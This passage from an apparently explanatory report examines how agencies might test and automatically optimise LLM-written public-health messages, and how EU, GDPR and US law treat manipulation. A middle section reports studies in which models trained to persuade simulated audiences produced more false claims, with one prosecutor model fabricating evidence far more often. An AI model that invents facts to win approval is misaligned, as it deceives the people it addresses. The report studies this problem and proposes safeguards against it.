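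With 2 million adults, the flu agency is one of the few bodies that could test whether the AI text works better than the best human text. It could send each text to 137,000 people and send no text to another 17,000. The remaining 1.7 million would get the human text as usual. If a text raises vaccination by 1.4 percentage points, the group without one would have about 240 fewer vaccinations. The agency could then detect a half-point advantage of one text over the other, which would be worth 10,000 vaccinations a year across all 2 million adults. A city with 100,000 adults is too small to run this trial. It should choose between drafts on accuracy, cost and languages, and should not claim that either one persuades better.

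Comparing one AI text with one human text also shows only which of those two texts works better. To learn whether AI drafting helps in general, the agency needs to test several drafts from each source, chosen in the same way. If staff pick the best of twenty AI drafts but use the only human draft they have, the AI text may do better because it was picked from more drafts.

### Choices to fix before the first text goes out

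The agency should settle the main choices before the trial and preregister them, that is, file a dated public plan before any results exist.

| Choice | What the flu agency could write down |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The best existing human text, plus a group that gets no text |
| Outcome | A flu shot in the vaccination records, wherever the person got it |
| Follow-up | Four weeks after the text and again at the end of the season |
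| Subgroups | Age 65 and over, preferred language, and whether vaccinated last year |
| Harms | Complaints, requests to stop, false statements and clinic waiting times, with a level at which texting stops |

A trial of free rides to pharmacies shows why a new intervention should be compared with the best existing message. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* covers more than 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. Some got text reminders that followed the best practices from earlier research, and others got reminders plus the offer of a free round trip to the pharmacy. The rides had no measurable benefit beyond the reminders, although experts and lay people had expected them to help. If the researchers had compared the reminders with ride offers only to no message at all, they could have credited the rides with the reminders'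 effect.

If the AI does more than one thing, the trial needs a group for each. The Beijing energy study, for example, had no group that received untailored tips. The design in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) is more informative. Researchers assigned 915 people to no message, material written by experts, one tailored message from GPT-4.1, or a conversation with a chatbot. Comparing the last two groups shows whether a conversation does more than a single AI message.

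The outcome should be something the agency can measure for everyone it assigned, including people who ignored the text. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) contrasts vaccination records, which meet this standard, with step counts, which exist only for people motivated enough to sync a pedometer. In the Chinese trial, about 19% of parents in each group dropped out before the analysis. The similar rates are reassuring, but the parents who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other.

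Fixing the main outcome in advance also prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering one later. Hou and colleagues originally listed parents' willingness as a joint main outcome, but made it secondary after they got access to vaccination records and before formal enrollment began. That change was sensible, but readers would have had good reason to distrust the result if the team had made it after seeing that willingness hadn't risen.

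Follow-up has to be long enough to give people time to act and to show whether an early gain shrinks, as one did at UCLA Health.

Subgroup results are easy to misread, so the agency should limit them to a few that could change its decisions. In China, the chatbot raised the share of parents who reached the main outcome by a similar amount in rural areas (5.8 percentage points) and urban ones (6.2). The effect looked strongest in rural areas when measured as a ratio, because parents with the chatbot were 8.8 times as likely to reach the outcome as those without it. But only 3 rural parents in the usual care group had reached it, so that ratio is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 28.

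A Norwegian trial shows how to plan for a subgroup from the start. According to its protocol, *Effectiveness of Text Messaging Nudging to Increase Coverage of Influenza Vaccination*, immigrants born in Poland or Ukraine get a flu vaccination reminder in Norwegian, one in the official language of their home country, or none. The flu agency could use the same design to test one of the more plausible benefits of an LLM, its ability to write to people in their own language.

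An agency should plan to measure harms as carefully as benefits. If it doesn't count complaints separately for each trial group, it cannot tell whether the AI text caused more of them. It should decide in advance who can stop the trial and at what point. It must also decide whether people need to consent to taking part.

### AI-led interviews

An LLM can also conduct interviews and follow up on the answers. An agency could use them to change behavior or to find out why an intervention worked. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, did both in a trial with 2,719 social media users. Each person had a conversation of about 14 minutes with an AI interviewer that followed one of four scripts.

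In one script, the AI drew out people's own reasons for using social media less. In another, it explored the pros and cons of cutting down, and in a third, it gave evidence and direct advice. The control group had a neutral interview with the AI about their daily routines, so the trial could separate the effect of the content from the effect of talking to an AI. The table shows how each group differed from the control group.

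| Script | Motivation right after (standard deviations) | Motivation two weeks later (standard deviations) | Reported daily use two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasons | +0.52 | +0.15 | 11 to 12 minutes less |
| Pros and cons | +0.21 | +0.07 | 11 to 12 minutes less |
| Direct advice | +0.43 | +0.16 | 24 minutes less |

The script that raised motivation most did not reduce social media use most, so an agency that wanted to reduce use would have picked the wrong script if it had chosen by how motivated people felt at the end of the conversation. Only the reduction from direct advice was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. People reported their own use, though for those who uploaded screenshots, the reports closely tracked the recorded times. Because 82% of participants already used social media more than they wanted to, the results are weak evidence about people who have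 decided against a vaccine.

*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends checking both that people receive the treatment assigned to them and that the AI follows its protocol. Human interviewers drift from a script in ways that are hard to track across thousands of conversations, but an AI interviewer leaves a full transcript of each one. Chopra and colleagues had an LLM score the transcripts against a standard manual for this kind of counseling, after testing its scores against those of human experts. They also asked participants how the interviewer had behaved.

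Such checks can find serious failures. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compared AI and human interviewers, the AI malfunctioned on the first day, repeating questions and, in one interview, producing long off-topic passages. The researchers discarded all four of that day's AI interviews and revised the system, which left 41 interviews to analyze. This was reasonable in a study of how well a working AI interviewer performs. An agency testing a service for the public should keep such failures in its results, because the public will experience them too.

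The most useful people for the flu agency to interview may be those who got a text but still didn't get a shot. One might explain that her clinic closes before her shift ends, a problem the agency can fix but couldn't discover by comparing vaccination rates. But an interview about flu shots is also a reminder to get one, and Hou and colleagues suspect that even their opening survey prompted some parents in the usual care group to act. The agency should therefore wait until after the final count of vaccinations to interview people.

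## Optimizing messages automatically while they are in use

The trials described so far end when one text is chosen, and everyone then gets that text. An automated loop instead keeps writing and testing new texts throughout the campaign.

In the flu campaign, a round might last a week. On Monday an LLM drafts ten texts and a bandit algorithm starts sending them to 50,000 adults. By Friday the algorithm is sending most people the three texts with the most replies. The LLM then receives those three texts, their response rates, and an instruction to write more like them.

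LLMs can't replace the testing in this loop. *LOLA* (Ye, 2024) used 17,681 headline tests from the news site Upworthy and found that no method based on LLMs alone could accurately pick the best headline. In simulations on the same data, combining an LLM's predictions with a bandit algorithm won more clicks than a standard A/B test, especially when there were few readers to test on.

### One step of Thompson sampling

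A fixed A/B test sends each text to a constant share of people until a planned end date. A bandit algorithm changes the shares as results arrive. One common method, Thompson sampling, makes each text's chance of being sent equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

Suppose 30 of 100 people have responded to text A and 36 of 100 to text B. B looks better, but the samples are too small to be sure, so the algorithm keeps a range of plausible response rates for each text, centered near 30% for A and 36% for B. For the next person, it draws one rate at random from each range and sends the text with the higher draw. If it draws 37% for A and 34% for B, for example, that person gets A, even though B has had the higher response rate so far.

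B's draw is about 6 percentage points higher than A's on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 for the difference, so B has the higher draw about four times in five. The algorithm then records the person's response, adjusts the range for the text she got, and repeats the step. If the same response rates held after 1,000 people per text, A's chance of having the higher draw would fall to about 1 in 500.

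A large campaign would optimize its messages in waves. As *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) explains, Thompson sampling divides each wave among the messages in proportion to the probability that each is the best. If message B had an 80% probability of being the best, about 8,000 of the next 10,000 adults would get it.

### How much a bandit gains

A bandit sends weak messages to fewer people than an even split would, which helps most when some variants are much worse than others and only a little when they are similar. If 31% of people get vaccinated after text A and 32% after text B, splitting 100,000 adults evenly leads to 500 fewer vaccinations than sending everyone B. A bandit can recover only some of those 500, because it has to send both texts before the results show which is better.

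Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, tried to discourage people from sharing false COVID-19 cures. In the first stage, a version of Thompson sampling assigned 4,761 Facebook users to 40 combinations of messages and warning labels. The estimated benefit to these participants over an even split was equivalent to a 1% reduction in sharing misinformation, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that the algorithm may have responded to misleading early results.

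A bandit also needs fast results. By the time the vaccination records arrive, the flu agency will already have texted most of its adults. A bandit is better suited to a utility that asks households to use less power on cold evenings, because smart meters can show the result within a day and there will be many more cold evenings.

### What happens to the evidence

Bandit data are harder to interpret than data from a fixed test. *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) used simulations to compare Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, with an even split between two options. When the options were equally good, a standard statistical test found a false difference in as many as 13% of the bandit experiments, instead of the intended 5%. When one option succeeded 55% of the time and the other 45%, the test detected the difference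 in 56% of the bandit experiments and 80% of those with an even split.

Both problems arise because an option that starts badly is then given to few people. Suppose two texts each have a true response rate of 30%, but by luck 25 of the first 100 people sent A respond, compared with 35 of the first 100 sent B. The bandit now sends most people B, whose average soon falls back toward 30%. A's average stays near 25% for much longer because few new people receive A. An analyst who looks at the data then may conclude that B is 5 points better.

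Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analyzed a different family of bandits, which always choose the option with the highest score. They proved that this bias is most serious when several options tie for best. Good flu reminders tend to perform about equally well, so the agency should expect near-ties. Trying the other options more often reduces the bias but sends more people worse messages.

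Statistical corrections help only partly. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, reweighting the data made the averages more accurate but hardly improved the error rates. Another correction reduced false positives to 5%, but the analysis then detected the real difference only 17% of the time. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) reports a newer method that narrows the margins of error by up to half. Some corrections also require each person's probability of receiving each text, so the agency should record these probabilities when it sends the texts.

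The same problem weakens evidence about harms. Suppose text A draws 1 complaint per 1,000 people and text B draws 2. If each text goes to 50,000 people, the agency would expect 50 complaints about A and 100 about B, which is a clear difference. If the bandit has instead sent B to 98,000 people and A to 2,000, the agency would expect 196 complaints about B and only 2 about A. A could easily draw 4 complaints by chance, and the two texts would then appear to have the same complaint rate.

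Changing conditions can mislead the agency too. Suppose 34% of people respond to either text in October, but only 26% do in December, when the people most willing to get the shot have already had it. If the bandit sends A to 8,000 people in October and 2,000 in December, and B the other way around, A averages 32.4% and B 27.6%. The analyst can avoid mistaking this gap for a difference between the texts by comparing them within each week. It is harder to correct a bandit that settled on a text before conditions changed. If news of a side effect makes a different text more suitable in November, the bandit may be slow to detect the change because it rarely sends that text.

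### Cheap drafts and false winners

An LLM can write 100 variants as easily as five, but testing more of them makes the winner's curse worse. Suppose 100 texts all have a true response rate of 30%, and each is sent to 2,000 people. Chance typically moves each measured rate up or down by about 1 percentage point (the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 2,000). The highest of the 100 measured rates will be, on average, about 2.5 times that far above 30%, so that text will appear to beat the average by about 2.6 points. If the flu agency chose it, the agency would expect 51,000 extra vaccinations and get none.

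The table divides 200,000 people evenly among different numbers of variants. The last column assumes that the variants' true response rates differ slightly, with about two-thirds of them within 0.3 points of the average.

| Variants | People per variant | Apparent lead of the winner if all are equally good | Real lead of the winner if drafts differ a little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 0.3 pp | 0.28 pp |
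| 20 | 10,000 | 0.9 pp | 0.31 pp |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2.6 pp | 0.21 pp |

Going from 20 drafts to 100 makes the result worse. The larger set probably contains a better text, but each draft is now tested on too few people to identify it. A bandit algorithm would reduce this loss by dropping weak drafts early, though it could also drop a good one that started badly.

The remedy is to retest the winner on new people and report only the second result, because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. The retest has to be as large as any other field trial, so showing a half-point lead over the existing text would again take about 137,000 people per group.

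Offer-Westort and colleagues built such a retest into their study. Some of the 40 combinations in the first stage had as few as 89 participants, so the researchers used that stage only to choose candidates. They then randomly assigned 10,531 new people to a control group, one of the four most promising treatments, or a policy that matched treatments to people. Two of the four treatments, fact-check labels and links to related articles, had no effect. A prompt to think about accuracy reduced people's stated willingness to share false posts by 2.3 points. If the researchers had stopped after the first stage, they might have recommended the labels and links too.

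### Clicks as a target

A loop also needs a target, and the easiest one to measure is often a proxy outcome. Suppose one flu text gets 12% of people to click the booking link and raises vaccination by 1 percentage point, while another gets 8% to click but raises vaccination by 1.4 points. A bandit that learns from clicks will favor the first text. If the agency sends that text to all 2 million adults, its dashboard will show a success, but 8,000 fewer people will be vaccinated than if it had sent the second.

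Companies already use click data to train LLMs. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to write ads like those that had drawn the most clicks. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, those who could use the model got clicks on about 3.3% of ad views, compared with about 3.1% for those with an earlier model, a relative increase of 6.7%.

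Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they use clicks as a substitute for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Their analysis covers clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether people bought more or whether the ads stayed accurate. They suggest using the same method for public campaigns on vaccination and energy use. An agency that did so would need to check whether the messages changed vaccination rates or energy use, and whether they stayed accurate.

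### The "Moloch's Bargain" experiment

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less honest. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

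Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content before and after training. The models had been prompted to stay truthful. The table shows results for text feedback, using items not used in training.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
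| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. Some of the errors were small and easy to miss. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

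However, the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about 3 more deceptive pitches in every 1,000. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of those checks found exactly the same share of deceptive pitches before and after training. The rise in false social media posts from Qwen is much clearer.

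The audience was also simulated. El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to them. But nobody trained a model on real people's choices, and El and Zou note that real people might recognize and reject false claims. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar details instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric still increased, but false election content did not increase on average.

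### Later evidence on persuasion and honesty

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger effect from a later experiment with a different design. An LLM played a prosecutor in historical London trials and tried to persuade another LLM, the juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented facts easier to identify. The researchers rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for changing the juror's belief. Against a skeptical juror, the prosecutor's fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

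Wei and colleagues also tested several remedies. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Training the model to recognize fabrications made it very good at spotting them but hardly changed how often it used forbidden tactics. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half, though persuasiveness then rose by only about a quarter. An agency should therefore build honesty into the optimization target rather than rely on an instruction to be truthful.

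The jurors in this experiment were simulated too, but there is related evidence from people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 LLMs in political conversations with 76,977 participants. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A flu text contains far fewer claims than a conversation, so the risk of inaccuracy per message may be lower.

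Most agencies will not retrain a model, but an algorithm that only selects among drafts can have a similar problem. If 2.6% of drafts contain a false claim, a batch of 100 will include two or three such drafts. If the false claim in one of them attracts more replies, the algorithm will send that draft to more and more people. Most recipients can then get a false message even though few of the drafts contain one.

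### A field study of bandits and LLMs

The two parts of the loop may not be equally useful. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of producing daily messages to encourage physical activity. Each day for four weeks, 54 people, mostly students, described their day and answered questions about their mood and confidence. The study app then sent them a message produced by one of the five methods, chosen at random, and they rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

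| Design | What chose the technique | Wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Fixed | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Fixed | 2.76 |
| LLM | LLM | LLM | 3.79 |
| LLM with history | LLM | LLM | 3.89 |
| Bandit with LLM | Bandit | LLM | 3.79 |

The designs selected from four techniques, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing people with others. LLM messages scored about a point higher than templates, but adding a bandit to the LLM did not significantly change the ratings. The LLM designs without a bandit stressed the benefits of exercise 60 to 70% of the time. The bandit used the four techniques more evenly, and some participants said they liked the variety.

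The comparison favored the LLM because only the LLM designs used what people had written about their day. One participant who wrote a long entry and got a generic reply complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." A companion paper, *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), notes that the templates were also much shorter, which may also have lowered their ratings. A longer template that mentioned the person's day might have closed some of the gap.

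The result for the bandit is also limited. Each design produced fewer than 200 ratings, which gave the bandit little to learn from. The ratings don't show whether anyone exercised more, and the 28 people who completed surveys before and after the study showed no clear change in motivation. The people the flu agency texts won't have written anything beforehand, so the LLM wouldn't have the main advantage it had in this study.

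For the flu campaign, a fixed test is the better choice. The season is short, the real outcome is known late, and good texts differ too little for a bandit algorithm to produce many extra vaccinations. If the agency wants to try automatic optimization anyway, it should limit it to a small group and set the controls beforehand.

### Controls for an automated loop

| Control | A possible setting for the flu agency |
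|---|---|
| Approved claims | Every factual claim must match the fact sheet; software blocks other numbers, dates and addresses |
| Harm measure | Complaints and STOP replies count against a text |
| Cap on variants | At most ten texts in use at once |
| Reserved control groups | 17,000 adults get no text, and 137,000 get the best human text all season |
| Stopping rules | One false statement, or twice the usual complaint rate, pauses a text |
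| Human approval | A named official reads every new text before each weekly round |

The harm measure has to affect which text the system selects. Suppose that, per 10,000 people, text A adds 140 vaccinations and draws 20 STOP replies, while text B adds 150 and draws 90. If the agency decides that five STOP replies cancel out one vaccination, A scores 136 and B scores 132, so the system selects A. Offer-Westort and colleagues similarly gave a shared false post twice the weight of a shared true one. Officials should choose such weights before the campaign and publish them. A false claim about the vaccine should disqualify a text however many vaccinations it adds.

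The reserved groups let the agency judge the loop as a whole. It would randomly assign another 137,000 adults to the loop at the start and keep everyone in their group until the end. This makes the comparison between the loop and the human text fair, even if the bandit often changes the shares inside the loop. The comparison also includes the effect of the weak texts that people received while the system was learning. Yanez, Liut and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits*, recommend keeping some evenly randomized assignment inside the loop as well, because a bandit can favor one email even when the emails work equally well.

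Staff should apply strict rules before declaring one message the winner, but they should act quickly when a message may be causing harm. If they check an ordinary test ten times during a campaign and stop as soon as it shows a significant difference, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 19%. To avoid this, they can wait for the planned end date or use the "always-valid" methods described in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024), which let them stop at any time. They should withdraw a text that may be frightening or misleading people without waiting for statistically significant evidence against it.

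The official who approves each round should see every new text beside the one it replaces, with the changes marked, so that she can catch embellishments. She should decide before she sees the response rates, since it is harder to reject a text with a high response rate. If nobody has time to read the new drafts one week, the system should keep sending the texts she approved last.

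## Checking the design against laws on manipulation

An official who approves every new text has to know which ones the law forbids. The most specific rule is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI. Its first two bans concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the limits come mostly from older rules about how governments spend money, inform the public and treat people equally.

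Article 5 binds both the provider that supplies an AI system and the deployer that uses it under its own authority. If the flu agency works in an EU country and buys its drafting system, it is the deployer. The ban covers only AI, so other laws would have to cover an official who writes a false text without it.

The main guide to the ban is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published them in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. They exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act's research exception, so a field trial on the public would not be exempt as research.

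### The elements of Article 5(1)(a)

A system breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it uses a forbidden technique that distorts people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely.

The Act names three kinds of technique. Subliminal techniques work "beyond a person's consciousness", such as an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. A plain text message can hardly work this way. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

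The European Commission applies the ban even when nobody intends the manipulation, as when a system picks up manipulative tactics from its training data or rewards. An automated loop that promotes a false flu text because it draws more replies could therefore meet this element of the ban even if every official wanted honest texts. In its guidelines, the Commission is more lenient about an LLM that occasionally makes something up, if its supplier has warned users and built in safeguards. But that leniency does not extend to sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, which include health, so the agency should not count on it.

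The technique must also have the aim or effect of "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". According to the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behavior. The Commission borrows from consumer law here. An authority normally considers how an average member of the targeted group would react, and does not have to prove that anyone's behavior changed. If a message is so personalized that no average recipient exists, the authority can consider the effect on particular people.

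A field trial can help show whether people took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Suppose a truthful text message raises vaccination by 1.4 percentage points, and the same message with a false claim added raises it by 2.4. The false claim would change about 20,000 decisions among 2 million adults. A gain over sending no message is not evidence of manipulation, because the truthful message changes decisions too.

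The last element, significant harm, can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on the recipient, another person or a group. The guidelines list several things to weigh:

- how severe the harm is, and whether it builds up over time
- how many people it affects
- how vulnerable they are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

Bruises and temporary discomfort are too minor to count as significant harm. Harm can be more serious when it affects many people, but the effect on each person must still be significant, so small annoyances to 2 million people would not be enough.

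### Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) protects people whose age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" makes them easier to exploit. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, because the European Commission presumes that these people are less able to make one when they are exploited. The article still applies only if the system distorts their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

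The categories matter for a system that infers recipients' traits or circumstances. Under the guidelines, the ban may cover temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt. The guidelines define disability as a long-term impairment, which would include some chronic illnesses but not a bad cold. Loneliness is not covered, although exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a).

An agency can use people's age without exploiting it. The flu agency can send people over 65 accurate information about their higher risk, and the guidelines expressly allow for systems that improve older people's health. Accidental bias is not automatically exploitation either, but an agency may be breaking the ban if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against poor people and that serious harm is likely, and does nothing about it.

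### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of people's ability to weigh information and decide for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. For example, a company may analyze customers' emotions to give them better support if the customers know about it. The Commission calls it manipulation if the company does this secretly to offer higher prices when customers are most likely to buy.

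Consent can also matter. Under the guidelines, a language app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if users know about them and freely agree. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, also protects lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. An unsolicited text to 2 million adults is not treatment of this kind, so the flu agency could not rely on that exception.

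### The law applied to three flu texts

The first text is the agency's plain reminder.

The second message reads, "We have set aside a flu shot for you at Elm Street clinic. Come by Friday or we'll give it to someone else." In fact, the clinic has set nothing aside and has plenty of doses.

The third goes to people who a model has inferred are in debt. It reads, "A week off sick would put you even further behind. Get your free shot tonight."

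| Element | Plain reminder | False reserved dose | Text tuned to debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | No | Yes, deception | Probably, because it uses a hidden inference to press on a weakness |
| Impaired informed decision | No | Likely, because recipients are misled about the cost of waiting | Arguable, because the claim may be true |
| Decision not otherwise taken | For some, who had forgotten | For some | For some |
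| Significant harm reasonably likely | No | No, for most people | No, if the shot is free and suitable |
| Banned by Article 5(1)(a) | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The false text is the clearest case of deception, but it leads people to get a flu shot, which benefits most of them. Serious side effects are very rare. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that any added risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, is about one or two cases per million doses. If the text led to 40,000 extra shots, the chance of even one such case would be below 10%. The argument for harm would be stronger if someone with a dangerous allergy hurried to the clinic, but the clinic's usual screening should prevent that harm.

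Heavy debt may count as an economic situation under Article 5(1)(b), so the third text could come under both bans. Neither is likely to apply, though, because the harm probably wouldn't be significant. The same would be true if the model had inferred a chronic illness and the text read, "With your heart, you can't risk the flu." That text could upset a recipient who has no heart condition, or reveal a real condition to someone else who picks up the recipient's phone. An authority might treat severe distress as significant harm, but one unpleasant message is unlikely to cause distress that severe.

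The harm element matters much more in other campaigns. Suppose a utility's AI system identified elderly customers in debt and pressed them to turn off their heating on freezing nights. Some could become seriously ill, and the utility could be breaking Article 5(1)(b) even if its only aim was to reduce demand.

### The gap for beneficial deception

The European Commission's guidelines illustrate the gap with a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover the chatbot because the temporary discomfort of quitting is "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". By the same reasoning, an agency could lie to people to get them vaccinated without breaking Article 5. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) observes that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation meant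 to benefit the user.

One argument for leaving the gap is that the bans carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The Commission says authorities should therefore interpret them narrowly. A ban on all deception by AI would also prohibit useful practices, such as fake phishing emails employers send to train their staff. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) adds that the law tolerates many forms of manipulation, such as parents promising children treats for eating their vegetables, and that manipulation is a legal wrong only with proof of some further harm. It includes nudges by public bodies among the manipulations that can be well intentioned.

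*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that even beneficial manipulation may harm people by overriding their autonomy or reasoning. This is close to the moral objection to nudging, but the Act treats impaired choice and significant harm as separate elements, so proving impaired choice does not by itself prove significant harm.

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) made a more practical criticism of the harm requirement, that harm can build up gradually without any single event serious enough to count. The final Act partly answers this, since its explanatory text covers cumulative harms and the ban extends to groups. It still does not deal well with lost trust. If people discover that the agency lied about a reserved dose, some may ignore next year's warning and become seriously ill. That harm would come from finding out about the lie, whereas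 Article 5 concerns harm from the decision the lie produced.

The gap may also be wider for a public agency than for a shop. EU consumer law bans misleading commercial practices even when they cause no significant harm, and its list of practices that are always unfair includes false claims that an offer will end very soon. Public bodies are not automatically exempt, and in 2013 the Court of Justice applied the law to BKK Mobil Oil, a German public health insurer that had warned its members of the disadvantages of leaving. But that insurer was trying to keep paying members, and offering a free flu shot may not be a commercial practice.

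The case for closing the gap is stronger for governments than for most other users, because a government can decide for itself that a lie is beneficial and then send it to everyone. The flu agency also gains little from the gap, because if the message "we have set aside a shot for you" works well, the clinic can make it true by setting one aside.

### Profiling under data protection law

A text that Article 5 does not prohibit can still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An agency needs a legal basis to use personal data. A public body usually relies on a task that the law gives it. Companies can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" instead, but a public body cannot do so when performing its tasks. Health data need a further justification, such as preventive medicine or the protection of public health.

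The plain reminder can probably meet these conditions if national law makes the agency responsible for vaccination. It uses little more than a phone number, an age and a vaccination record. Inferring debt is much harder to justify, because the agency would have to show that it needs to know who is in debt to promote a free shot. The rules on health data also apply when the agency infers an illness. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data from which someone can deduce sensitive information get the same protection as the sensitive information itself.

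The GDPR also requires fairness. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, says this rules out using data in ways that are unexpected, misleading or unjustifiably detrimental to the person. Few people would expect a flu reminder to use data about their debts. The fairness rule is less useful against the text falsely saying that a dose is reserved, because the agency could send it to everyone without profiling anyone.

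When an agency relies on its public task as its legal basis, recipients have a right to object, and the agency must tell them so no later than its first message. This right covers more than stopping messages by replying STOP. If a recipient objects to profiling, the agency must stop using her data to choose her messages unless it has compelling grounds that override her interests. It could send her the standard reminder instead.

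Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. Such decisions need a basis in specific legislation, a contract or explicit consent, and stricter rules apply if the decisions use health data. If an official approves six texts in advance but the system chooses which one each person gets, that choice may well be fully automated. It is less clear whether the choice affects people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

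European data protection authorities addressed a similar question in their guidelines on profiling. They concluded that targeted advertising usually does not have a similarly significant effect, but that it can, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, and whether the advertiser uses knowledge of their vulnerabilities. One of their examples is a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans.

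Choosing between a morning and an evening reminder therefore falls well below the threshold. The debt text comes closer because it uses a vulnerability, though the result is a free shot and not another loan. A system that decides who gets a voucher or a nurse's call is more likely to reach the threshold, since the people it passes over lose something of value. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the GDPR's "significant effect" is broader than the AI Act's "significant harm". Profiling voters to target political messages, for example, could have a significant effect without causing significant harm, so an agency has to apply the two tests separately.

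### The United States

US law focuses on whether a federal agency hides its role. Congress's annual spending laws forbid agencies to use their funds for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorized. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, applies this ban to self-praise, purely partisan material and covert propaganda. Propaganda is covert when an agency hides from its audience that it is the source.

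The Environmental Protection Agency broke this rule in 2014, according to a GAO decision the following year. It wrote a message supporting its clean water policy and had 980 supporters post it on social media at once, to an audience of about 1.8 million. Readers could not tell that the agency had written the message because it read like each supporter's own opinion.

An LLM would make this kind of campaign much easier. If a federal health agency used one to write hundreds of posts in the voices of local parents who had just had their flu shots, the same ban on covert propaganda would apply. It would not apply to a text message that named the agency, even if the message falsely promised a reserved dose, because the ban concerns a message's source and not its accuracy. In 2004, GAO found important omissions in federal advertising about new Medicare benefits but no violation.

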